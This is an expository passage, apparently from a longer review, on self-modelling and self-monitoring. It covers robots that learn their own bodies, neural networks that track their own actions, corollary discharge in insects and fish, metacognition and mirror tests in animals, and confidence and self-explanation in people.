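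Self-modelling is one of the 20 features that Shiller and colleagues consider. A system has it if it maintains a working model of its own capabilities and states, which it can use to predict its behaviour, understand its limits and tell itself apart from others. One indicator is whether the system represents itself differently from other things. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator. Each stance determines how much each feature matters, so evidence of self-modelling can count heavily on one stance and very little on another. Shiller and colleagues do not treat any indicator as necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

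They then average the stances' results, giving more weight to stances that a small group of experts found more plausible. Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, but much less strongly than it did for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. It strongly favoured consciousness in chickens, and even more strongly in humans. These results combine evidence about all the features, so they don't show how much of the difference between the results for chickens and chatbots is due to self-modelling.

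## Experiments with small networks and robots that model themselves

Engineers can test what a self-model contributes by building the same system with and without one and comparing the two. In small networks and robots, they can also choose whether the self-model represents the system's body, its actions or its own processing. Only a model of the system's own processing comes close to classifying the system's own classifications.

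### Robots that learn their own bodies

In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. It worked out its own structure in four steps:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its program generated 15 candidate models of the body to account for the readings so far.
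3. The program searched for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.
4. After 16 rounds, the program used the best candidate to design a way of walking, which the robot then tried.

When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and walked differently. Robots that made the same number of movements at random found the correct structure less often. Bongard and colleagues thought that recovering by trial and error without a model would take hundreds or thousands of physical tests.

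This self-model represented the robot's body, but the method also involved a modest form of self-monitoring. The robot could not compare its models with its actual structure, but it could measure how much they disagreed with one another. Over 30 runs, the models tended to disagree more when they were less accurate (a correlation of 0.425). However, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share.

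Later robots learned their shape from camera images. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that predicts the space its whole body will fill from the angles of its joints. That robot needed five calibrated depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023; journal version 2025) needed only one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*. The camera filmed a four-jointed arm in 12,000 poses. A network then learned to estimate, for any point in space and any set of joint angles, whether the arm occupied that point and whether the camera could see it there. Together, these estimates form a predicted silhouette, and training reduced the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes.

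The arm used this model to plan. It traced a spiral by searching for joint angles that would put its tip in the right place, and it steered round obstacles whose positions the programmers supplied. When Hu and colleagues replaced one link with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes stopped matching the camera's images, and retraining on new images restored the match. The study's numerical comparisons measure how well the model predicts images, not how much better the arm moves with a self-model than with another kind of controller.

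Hu and colleagues compare the arm to a person learning from a mirror. A person has to discover that the reflection is their own, but the programmers settled this for the arm in advance by painting it black and blue, putting it in front of a plain background and using a colour filter to pick out its pixels. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) found that, with such methods, blurred or noisy images impaired robots' shape predictions, planning and recovery from damage, though cleaning up the images restored most of the performance.

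A model can also match the images and still be wrong about the body, for example by putting a joint in the wrong place. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) therefore used measured positions of a robot's hand to locate the axes around which the robot's joints turn. On a real six-jointed arm, their learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model.

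Some damaged robots can adapt without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with methods that directly adjust how a robot moves. Those methods can work very well on well-defined tasks, but they often assume that the damaged robot still resembles the simulation its designers prepared. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes.

A model of the body can also supply a goal. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025), a simulated infant learns which patterns of sensation are usual for its body. When a sticker on its body produces an unusual pattern, the infant reaches for the sticker, because its program chooses actions expected to restore the usual sensations. The designers supplied the rule of reducing mismatches, but the infant learned what is usual from its own experience. This partly meets Horibe and Suzuki's requirement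 that an agent generate its own goals.

### Looking for a self that nobody added

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for a self-model in a network that had no separate component for one. They trained the network to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, turn on the spot and hop, switching repeatedly between the three. They trained control networks on a single behaviour for just as long.

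In the network that kept switching, one large group of units changed much less than the rest whenever the behaviour changed. The controls showed this pattern only weakly. Freezing the stable group while the robot learned a new behaviour harmed learning less than freezing an equally large group of other units, but disabling it harmed learning more.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a "self" because, they say, the agent is the only thing all the tasks have in common. But the tasks also share a floor, the force of gravity and a format for sensor readings, and the stable group might encode any of these. To find out, one could change the robot's body while keeping its world the same, and then do the reverse. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest part of this test, using robots whose bodies people repair or extend.

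### A network that affects what it observes

A robot's actions change more from moment to moment than its body does. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, asks when a network that predicts its inputs comes to distinguish the changes it causes from other changes. The network has 192 units and an internal state that carries over between steps and is never reset. It predicts four signals, each made of two overlapping waves and a little noise. Its state also determines an action, a single number, and the simulated world adds twice this number to the first signal. The action doesn't affect the other three signals.

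Once the network was trained, Ye disconnected the action. The network's error on the first signal rose to 13.8 times its earlier level, while its errors on the others did not change. The network had therefore been accounting for its own influence on that signal alone, although nobody had specified which signal it affected.

Any sudden change to the first signal might have caused a similar rise, so Ye also trained a matched control in which random numbers replaced the network's actions. These numbers had the same average, spread and step-to-step correlation as the actions, but they didn't depend on the network's state. During 2,000 steps without the action, the original network recovered to 74.8 per cent of its normal accuracy and the control to 57.2 per cent.

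To measure what the network gains from information about its own actions, Ye compares two predictors. Both receive the network's state, but only one receives the action. *Agency gain* is the difference between their squared errors:

*A* = Err(world) − Err(self)

Err(self) is the error of the predictor that receives the action, and Err(world) is the error of the one that doesn't. Suppose the action is 1, which raises the first signal by 2, and the informed predictor is off by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. If the other predictor expects no action, it is off by 2.1, for a squared error of 4.41. The agency gain is the difference, 4.40, so the action accounts for 99.8 per cent of the uninformed predictor's squared error.

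This formula measures how useful a number is for prediction. The gain would be just as large if a neighbour's device pushed the first signal and the informed predictor received the neighbour's commands, so a large gain doesn't show that the action is the network's own.

The gain also doesn't show that a network has learned to act. When the actions were random, the informed predictor's error was 98.8 per cent lower than the other's. After Ye trained the network to act, and let it choose whichever of four candidate actions made the predictors disagree most, the reduction fell to 80.7 per cent. To tell the two stages apart, Ye relies on a second test, which replaces the informed predictor's action input with zero. This multiplied the error by 17.3 in the trained network and left it almost unchanged in the untrained one. But Ye grants that the predictor already relied on the action in both stages.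 Removing the untrained network's actions made little difference because they were already close to zero during the test.

### Can the network record that it has just acted?

Ye's network acted in bursts separated by quiet periods. Ye used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal state, to check whether the state recorded these bursts. In the 50 steps after a burst, the probe detected "recently acted" in only 12.3 per cent of cases, even though training had pushed the network to record this fact. The network could compensate for its actions without keeping a readable record of them.

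Ye then gave the network one more input, a trace *τ* of its past actions:

*τ*(*t*) = 0.95 *τ*(*t* − 1) + 0.05 |*a*(*t*)|

At each step the trace keeps 95 per cent of its previous value and adds a small share of the size of the current action *a*. With this input, the probe detected "recently acted" in 56.5 per cent of cases. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement, and concludes that the trace turns implicit knowledge into an explicit self-representation.

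A simpler explanation is that the network received the answer in the trace. When a burst ends, the trace falls by 5 per cent at each step, to about 60 per cent of its last value after 10 steps and 8 per cent after 50, so its value shows how recently the network acted. It is like the logging thermostat's record, except that old entries fade. Ye replies that the same training without the trace left the probe at 12.3 per cent, so training alone could not produce the record. The comparison shows that the trace matters, but a network that merely copied the trace into its state would get the same improvement. A probe attached to the trace alone would show how much the network adds.

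Ye's explanation of why the network couldn't keep its own record is also incomplete. An attempt to read past actions from slowly changing averages of the network's state never detected more than 34 per cent of cases, which Ye attributes to exponential decay. But the network's slowest units keep 98 per cent of their value at each step, so they decay more slowly than the trace does. A more likely explanation is that the trace receives the size of the action directly, while the units receive it mixed into a varying signal, where positive and negative inputs can cancel out.

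The trace didn't improve the network's predictions. The informed predictor removed 80.7 per cent of the other predictor's error with the trace and 81.1 per cent without it. This supports Ye's claim that a system can predict the effects of its actions well without representing that it has acted.

Ye also linked the state to words, pairing sentences such as "i moved" with the moments after a burst and "the world changed" with quiet periods. A probe could then match states to sentences with 80.1 per cent accuracy, against 64.4 per cent in the control. But Ye chose the word "i", and "a push has just stopped" would have fitted the same states.

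Most of Ye's figures come from a single run with one random seed, using artificial signals. In later runs, where the network also learned to choose its actions, the probe's detection rate varied from 21.5 to 66.3 per cent depending on the training schedule. With so much variation, nobody can tell from single runs how large the trace's effect is.

### What survives when training stops

Another of Ye's experiments avoided the problem of the supplied answer because it used no trace. Ye trained the network to represent whether it was acting *now*, and a classifier could read this from its state with 95.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.9 per cent in the matched control. Ye then removed the training signal, froze all the connections and ran both networks for 5,000 more steps. Accuracy was 94.9 per cent in the original network and 53.9 per cent, close to chance, in the control.

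Ye concludes that a network sustains a self-representation only when the representation is causally useful. This is hard to establish with frozen connections, because without learning, nothing could select a useful encoding or discard a useless one during those 5,000 steps. The control may have scored 91.9 per cent only because training kept readjusting it to recent events, in which case it never had a stable encoding to lose.

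The network's own actions were also more predictable than the control's random numbers. The network computes each action from its state, so the state contains everything needed to predict the action. The random numbers had similar statistics, but no network could predict them exactly from its state. The experiment may therefore show only that a network more easily recognises an influence it can predict, whether or not the network causes it. A better control would use outside pushes that follow a pattern the network can learn.

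### Learning from what one has caused

Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, asks whether an agent behaves differently when it detects its own influence. Han rebuilt Ye's pair of predictors in a small agent that could take an action with harmful consequences. One version only measured its influence, while the other also used the measurement to set how strongly each experience altered its lasting preferences. Their agency gains were almost identical, at 0.825 and 0.828, and both avoided the harm while they had a memory of past episodes. After Han cleared that memory, the second version still avoided the harm every time, and the first never did.

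The experiment's design largely produced this contrast. Han had switched off lasting learning in the first version, so once its memory was gone, nothing remained to make it avoid the harm. The result still shows that a system can detect its own influence without being changed by it.

Another simulation is more informative because all its agents could learn. Han scores each event from 0 to 1 on whether it belongs to the agent, whether the agent caused it and whether it matters, then multiplies the scores to set how much the agent learns. If an event belongs to the agent and matters but the agent didn't cause it, the product is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Averaging the scores would give two thirds. When most events failed one of the three conditions, agents that multiplied the scores learned to prefer the right action and agents that averaged them learned to prefer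 the wrong one. Averaging failed only when fewer than about 40 per cent of events met all three conditions.

A record of what it has caused can therefore keep an agent from mistaking coincidences for effects of its actions as it learns. A thermostat that learned from experience would need something similar, or it might attribute the warmth of a sunny afternoon to the furnace. However, the self-model in Han's agent concerns actions and their effects, and doesn't assess the agent's classifications.

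### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues came closer to a model of classifying in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024). They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour pictures and film reviews while also predicting the activity of some of their own internal units. Training minimised a weighted sum of the classification error and the self-prediction error.

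Training can reduce a network's error in predicting its own activity either by improving the prediction or by making the activity simpler, because changing the connections changes both. On all three tasks, the networks that predicted themselves became simpler by two measures. The connections to their final layer varied less in strength, and they had fewer effective parameters.

The self-predicting networks didn't generally classify better. Accuracy rose slightly on the reviews, but on the other tasks it stayed about the same or fell a little. The smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits properly when self-prediction had too much weight in training.

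The networks produced their self-predictions as a separate set of outputs and never used them to classify. Premakumar and colleagues removed these outputs before measuring complexity, so the networks they found to be simpler no longer had a self-model. Learning to predict itself had changed the network in the way that an ordinary penalty on large connection strengths might. In the simplest networks, the final layer also receives the activity it has to predict, so it could succeed by copying it. Self-monitoring requires judging whether a classification is right, which is different from predicting how a unit will respond to a picture.

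*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a more demanding kind of self-model. The network makes controlled changes to parts of its own structure and learns to predict the consequences, much as the four-legged robot learned about its legs by moving them. This could give the network information that it wouldn't get from predicting its own activity, since a unit's activity may be easy to predict and still have no effect on the answer.

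In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) asked whether self-prediction helps networks interact with one another. Their networks classified pictures using attention, a mechanism that controls how much each part of a picture influences later processing. Some also learned to predict their own attention. Each network then had to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments; guessing would give 50%.

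| | Judge predicts its own attention | Judge does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged network predicts its own attention** | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| **Judged network does not** | 54.6 | 52.8 |

On average, a self-model improved a network's judgments of others by about 6 points and others' judgments of that network by about 22 points. It did not significantly change how well the networks classified pictures.

Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together, with a penalty whenever both coloured the same spot. Pairs in which both networks had a self-model earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without self-models. In the mixed pairs, the network without a self-model learned to colour more and more of the picture, apparently because its partner had become easy to predict.

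The self-model may not be the only cause of this. The networks that predicted their attention also had a mechanism that switched parts of it off, and the judges saw the records after this editing. A record full of zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled copy, whether or not the network that produced it can predict its own attention. Testing a network that edits its attention without learning to predict it would separate the two explanations.

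## Experiments on self-monitoring in animals and people

Engineers know which self-models they have built into a network, but researchers have to infer which ones an animal has. They do this by recording from nerves, rearranging the senses, or offering choices that an animal should handle better if it can monitor itself. The simplest experiments concern the signals that an animal's own movements cause.

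### Signals an animal causes itself

When a fly turns left, the scene sweeps to the right across its eyes. If its surroundings move to the right, the fly turns right to follow them, a reflex that keeps its view steady. In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt asked why this reflex doesn't cancel every turn the fly makes. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the experiment that ruled out the simplest answer, that the fly switches the reflex off while it moves.

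Von Holst and Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down, which swapped left and right in its vision. If the reflex were off while the fly moved, it should have moved normally. Instead, once it began to turn either way, it kept circling. They concluded that the fly's brain uses a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, to predict how the scene will sweep across its eyes and subtract that sweep from what it sees. If we count a rightward sweep as +1, a normal fly turning left sees +1 and expects +1, so it has nothing to correct. The fly with the inverted head sees −1 but still expects +1. The difference is −2, so the reflex turns it further left. This explanation became known as the reafference principle, after their word for self-caused input.

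The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry found similar circling in a fish after he rotated one of its eyes and covered the other. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received signals from the rotated eye, but not when he removed other areas. His term "corollary discharge" now covers any signal from the motor system that changes how an animal processes sensation, including efference copies.

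Crickets have an even simpler mechanism. A male field cricket sings by rubbing its wings together, producing about 100 decibels close to the ears on its front legs. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, Poulet and Hedwig removed one wing from each of several crickets so that their singing movements made no sound, and played them imitation song. A neuron tuned to the pitch of the song fired at 337 spikes a second between chirps but only 97 during them. For a neuron tuned to higher pitches, the rate fell from 353 to 108. The suppression persisted when Poulet and Hedwig isolated part of the nervous system so that it produced the rhythm of the song without movement, so the suppression came from the motor system and not from the feeling of moving wings.

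Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced the suppression of a singing cricket's auditory neurons to a single neuron. Activating it damped the auditory neurons, and silencing it removed the damping. The damping protects the cricket's hearing, because loud song would otherwise leave the auditory neurons less sensitive. In resting crickets, imitation song reduced the response to a quieter sound from 5.6 spikes to 4.4. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that singing crickets also damp their response to the air currents from their own wings, so these currents don't trigger an escape response.

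The silently singing crickets barely registered sounds that came from a loudspeaker. The neuron damps the response to any sound that arrives during a chirp, whether or not the cricket made it. This works because the loudest sound at that moment is nearly always the cricket's own.

Some African electric fish use a more sophisticated method, cancelling only the disturbance they expect from their own electric pulses. For about a tenth of a second, each pulse disturbs the receptors that detect prey, and ignoring all input for that long would hide the prey. Curtis Bell showed that the fish learn what to expect. He used paralysed fish, which still issued the command for a pulse but couldn't produce one, and delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the brain responded strongly at first and hardly at all after several minutes. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons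 responded to the command alone with roughly the inverse of their original response. Fukutomi and Carlson call this a "negative image" of the expected input.

Bell's fish learned to cancel pulses that Bell had produced. Its brain treated any signal that reliably followed its command as its own. Similarly, Ye's informed predictor would have benefited just as much from a neighbour's commands if those had moved the signal. In nature, signals that reliably follow the fish's command rarely come from anything else, so the fish needs no further test of ownership.

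The prediction must also change as the body does. Testosterone lengthens males' pulses in some species, and age can lengthen pulses too. A 2026 study by Martin Jarzyna and Bruce Carlson, described in Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies*, compared hormone-treated fish, fish of different ages and two species with very different pulses. In each comparison, the timing of the internal signal shifted at the same small group of neurons. A fish can thus keep an accurate model of one aspect of itself by adjusting one part of a circuit.

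Fields and colleagues point out in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that the immune system's components recognise molecules regardless of where the molecules came from. In autoimmune disease, these components attack the body's own tissue. Immunologists nevertheless often describe the immune system, too, as distinguishing self from other. Unlike the cricket's neuron, which responds to something the cricket is doing, an immune cell has no comparable signal that a molecule belongs to the body it defends.

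### Declining a difficult test

An animal can use an efference copy to interpret an input, but not to assess whether the interpretation is right. To find out whether animals can make such assessments, researchers let them decline a test. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed the third paddle for low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes.

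An animal that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should decline difficult tests more often than easy ones. It should also be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it can't avoid, because the unavoidable ones include those it would have declined. An informative monitor improved the cat-and-dog classifier's accuracy in the same way.

Other processes can produce the same patterns. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton compares three of them with introspection, meaning a kind of access to one's own cognitive states that an onlooker lacks.

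| Explanation | Why the animal declines | How to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cue | It has learned that certain stimuli seldom bring a reward | Change the stimuli or the task |
| Behavioural cue | It has learned that its own hesitation seldom precedes a reward | Offer the choice before the test appears |
| Response competition | No answer attracts it strongly, so declining wins by default | Offer the choice before or after the test |
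| Introspection | It detects a weak memory or its own uncertainty | Not applicable |

The dolphin study ruled out none of these. The dolphin could have learned to avoid tones just below 2,100 hertz, it visibly wavered over them, and all three paddles were available at once.

In 2001, Hampton designed a stricter test for rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test before the test appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less attractive one. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were made to take, and they declined more often after longer delays. When Hampton showed no picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the large majority of tests. The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys could not have learned which ones to avoid. Hampton tentatively concluded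 that introspection was the most likely explanation.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this design for rats in 2007. Each rat heard a noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). A correct answer earned six food pellets, a mistake earned none, and declining earned three (Crystal 2019, *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*). The rats showed both patterns. Yet a rat that guessed between the two levers would also earn three pellets on average. Declining could therefore reduce a rat's risk, but it could not increase the average reward unless the rat's answers were worse than guesses.

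In 2013 Clint Perry and Andrew Barron reported similar behaviour in honeybees. The bees received a reward for choosing correctly between visual patterns and a punishment for choosing wrongly, but they could also leave without choosing. They left more often on difficult trials, which raised their success rate, and carried this behaviour over to a new task. Perry and Barron left open whether the bees were responding to uncertainty or to learned associations.

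### The associative explanation

Animals have plenty of time to learn associations in these experiments because they typically need many hundreds of trials before they decline tests strategically, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. Smith and colleagues showed in 2008 that a simple response-strength model, with no representation of uncertainty, could produce both patterns.

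In their model, each possible answer attracts the animal more strongly the more clearly the stimulus seems to call for it. Declining always attracts the animal weakly and to the same degree, because it always brings a small reward. The animal does whatever attracts it most. Suppose a rat's impression of a noise varies from trial to trial. Of 100 noises lasting 4.42 seconds, 40 seem clearly long, 20 seem clearly short and 40 seem in between. When a noise seems in between, neither answer attracts the rat much, so it declines if it can and guesses if it can't. Of 100 noises lasting 8 seconds, 98 seem clearly long and two seem in between.

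| Length of noise | Declined when allowed | Correct when forced | Correct when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds (easy) | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| 4.42 seconds (difficult) | 40% | 60% | 67% |

The rat declines more of the difficult tests, and being able to decline improves its accuracy more on those tests than on easier ones. Crystal reports that the model also reproduces the results for Hampton's monkeys, including the trials with no picture, if weak memories replace unclear noises. Mike Le Pelley obtained similar results with a model based on ordinary associative learning. Crystal now says that such models undermine the evidence for metacognition that his own rats had seemed to provide.

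Foote (2010) tried to exclude these models in *Play It Again* by letting rats choose between taking the test and hearing the noise again. On some trials, the rats had to hear it again. A rat that asks for a repeat because it is unsure should do worse afterwards than a rat that has to hear one, since some of the rats forced to hear a repeat already knew the answer. The rats showed this pattern on difficult noises, and Foote's simulation of a model without metacognition supported the conclusion that they were monitoring themselves. Crystal's assessment nine years later was more sceptical.

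Other researchers have delayed feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that an animal cannot easily connect a reward with a particular stimulus. Nate Kornell and colleagues had monkeys bet tokens on answers they had already given, and the monkeys kept betting sensibly when the task changed from perception to memory. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain such results, but grants that no standard test rules out every alternative. Kornell's monkeys, for example, answered more slowly when they were wrong, so they could have based their bets on their own speed. Crystal had argued five years earlier that the response-strength model also accounts for some of the delayed-feedback results, and that asserting a consensus would not resolve the dispute. He wants explicit models of metacognition, so that researchers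 can look for an experiment where their predictions differ from those of the simpler models.

Part of the dispute is about what self-monitoring is. The response-strength model resembles the monitor that flagged photographs whose "cat" and "dog" scores were close. Proust thinks a feeling that guides thought in this way could be metacognitive without any concept of uncertainty. But no part of the model has the function of tracking whether an answer is right. In the model, the rat's tendency to decline is equally strong whatever it hears, so it declines only when its tendencies to give the other responses are weaker. Similarly, a thermostat could turn off its heating whenever its sensor signal was faint, without assessing the sensor.

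Hampton's distinction between private and public cues may also be too strict. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, hesitation contributes to the confidence that people report, so a definition of metacognition that excludes a monkey's use of its own hesitation would also exclude some human confidence. Monkeys also share some human illusions of confidence. In *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, Beran and Friedlein describe a 2017 experiment by Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues in which monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, though they remembered those pictures no better. Because the ease of seeing a picture didn't predict success, the monkeys are unlikely to have learned this betting pattern during the task. They seem to judge their memories, as people often do, by how easily they process the material.

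The monkeys' monitoring may extend beyond the strength of single memories. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that they can tell how well they remember which of two events came first. Hampton (2019) was also less tentative than before, writing that some of the metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection. But the models that Crystal describes would weaken this conclusion if they fit the same results, whether or not they are true.

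### Recognising oneself in a mirror

Mirror tests check whether an animal can connect something it sees with its own body. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees that were used to mirrors. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks on their own faces. Researchers have since reported successes in dolphins, an Asian elephant, magpies and, more controversially, a small reef fish called the cleaner wrasse.

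The wrasse eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, so it has good reason to notice coloured spots. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019) explains another advantage of testing this species, which is that a wrasse following instinct would bite the mirror, just as it bites parasites off other fish. The experimenters instead looked for marked fish that scraped their own throats on the bottom of the tank.

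Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, put a brown mark resembling a parasite on the throats of 14 new fish. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks did not have this effect. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), all ten fish passed, scraping their throats an average of 2.85 times an hour. They never did so before they had the mark or before they could see the mirror.

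The primatologist Frans de Waal had doubts about the original study. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), he notes that the fish swam upside down in front of the mirror and repeated some odd movements up to 400 times a day. The fish might have been testing how the reflection responds, but nobody could tell whether they were. It was also hard to establish that marked fish were looking at themselves, even when they turned the marked side towards the mirror. De Waal favours treating self-awareness as a matter of degree, so that an animal's result need not classify it as either self-aware or not.

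Later tests used photographs, which don't move with the fish. According to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* (2024), wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers alike. After passing the mirror test, they were much less aggressive towards photographs of themselves. Familiarity with the face might explain this, since fish can tolerate neighbours they know. But in the 2023 study, most of the fish scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark added, which familiarity alone would not explain.

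A wrasse that scrapes its throat after seeing a mark there in a mirror has to link "that throat has a parasite" with the throat it can scrape, just as Perry's shopper had to link the person spilling sugar with himself. To do this, the fish needs a representation of its own body that it can match to an image. The robot arm of Hu and colleagues didn't make this link itself, because its programmers had specified which pixels showed the arm. But passing a mirror test doesn't show self-monitoring, because the fish doesn't have to judge whether it has seen the mark correctly.

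### Scoring confidence separately from accuracy

We can't measure how well people monitor themselves just by correlating their stated confidence with their accuracy. As *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* points out, people catch more of their own mistakes when a task is easy for them, so the correlation partly measures how good they are at the task.

People also differ in how they use confidence scales. Suppose two people each get 80 of 100 answers right. One gives every right answer a confidence of 4 and every wrong answer a 3, while the other gives them 2 and 1. The first person is much more confident, but both separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly. *The future of metacognition research* (2024) calls a person's general level of confidence their metacognitive *bias*, and their ability to separate right from wrong answers their metacognitive *sensitivity*.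 The distinction applies to animals too. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) presents an evolutionary model of the declining test that treats bias and metacognition as two traits that evolve together.

The most common way to allow for both problems uses signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes a signal from the alternatives. Suppose a striped patch appears on the left or the right of a screen. A viewer answers "right" on 84 per cent of trials when it is on the right and on 16 per cent when it is on the left. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is

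*d′* = *z*(0.84) − *z*(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. We then look only at her confidence ratings and ask what *d′* a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce ratings that separate right from wrong answers that well. The result is called *meta-d′*. If hers is 1.5, her *M-ratio* is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

An M-ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence ratings use all the information that went into her answers. According to *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington's disease gene carriers*, a lower ratio indicates some noise in the ratings, while a ratio above 1 implies that she has further information about herself or the task. This can happen when she presses the wrong button and realises at once.

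*Metacognitive Information Theory* notes that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on how well people perform the task. A difference in M-ratio between two groups is therefore hard to interpret if one group also answers more accurately.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

*Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, while also doing a memory task. When the memory task required them to rearrange what they were holding in mind, their confidence ratings distinguished less well between correct and incorrect answers, but they judged the pattern's position just as well. Confidence therefore seems to be more than a readout of the process that produces an answer, and monitoring seems to use some resources that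 the judgement doesn't need.

In principle, the reverse can also happen, with someone answering at chance but having confidence that distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. *I know that I know* considers the possibility that answers and confidence depend on partly separate streams of information, which could produce this pattern. The information behind the person's confidence may arrive too late for them to switch to the other answer when they know they are wrong.

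Confidence also differs from experience. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) biased people's judgements of lines in several ways and found that their confidence didn't always change with how the lines looked to them. A person's assessment of how reliable their judgement is can therefore be a poor guide to what they are experiencing. This is another reason to keep self-monitoring separate from consciousness.

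### Explaining one's own choices

People are much worse at saying what caused their judgements. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

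Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with theories they share with everyone else. They supported this by describing some of their experiments to outsiders, whose guesses about what would influence people closely matched the participants' own explanations. This is Hampton's test for private access applied to reasons. If an onlooker can explain my choice as well as I can, my explanation is no evidence that I introspected.

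Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another reading of the stocking experiment in 2014. They argued that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the order of the comparisons, but the shoppers would still have chosen by comparing pairs. A shopper who said she chose the last pair for its quality might therefore have been right about how she chose, even if she misjudged the quality.

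Later experiments avoid this difficulty by eliciting reasons that cannot be the real ones. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which could not have led to the original choice.

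These results support Kornblith's distrust of the reasons people give on reflection, but they don't show that people are equally bad at detecting their own errors. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* describes people's metacognitive judgments about their perceptual decisions as generally accurate. The wine taster who hesitates at the right moments but gives fanciful reasons for her verdicts is therefore realistic.

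### One threshold or several capacities?

The evidence from different species doesn't fit well with a single threshold of self-representation. If there were one, animals that pass a demanding test should also pass the easier ones. Rhesus monkeys decline tests when their memories are poor, but Kohda and colleagues say that, on conservative readings of the evidence, only great apes convincingly recognise themselves in mirrors. Cleaner wrasse pass the mirror test, but passing it is no evidence that they know when they are unsure.

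Failing the mirror test is weak evidence that an animal can't recognize itself, however. If Kohda and colleagues had used only blue and green marks, the wrasse would have failed, and we might have attributed this to their minds rather than to the color of the marks. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to touch a spot of laser light on their faces, at first with a laser strong enough to irritate the skin. The monkeys later touched marks that they could see only in a mirror, and used mirrors to inspect parts of their bodies. The training may have given them a new capacity, or a reason to use one they already had.

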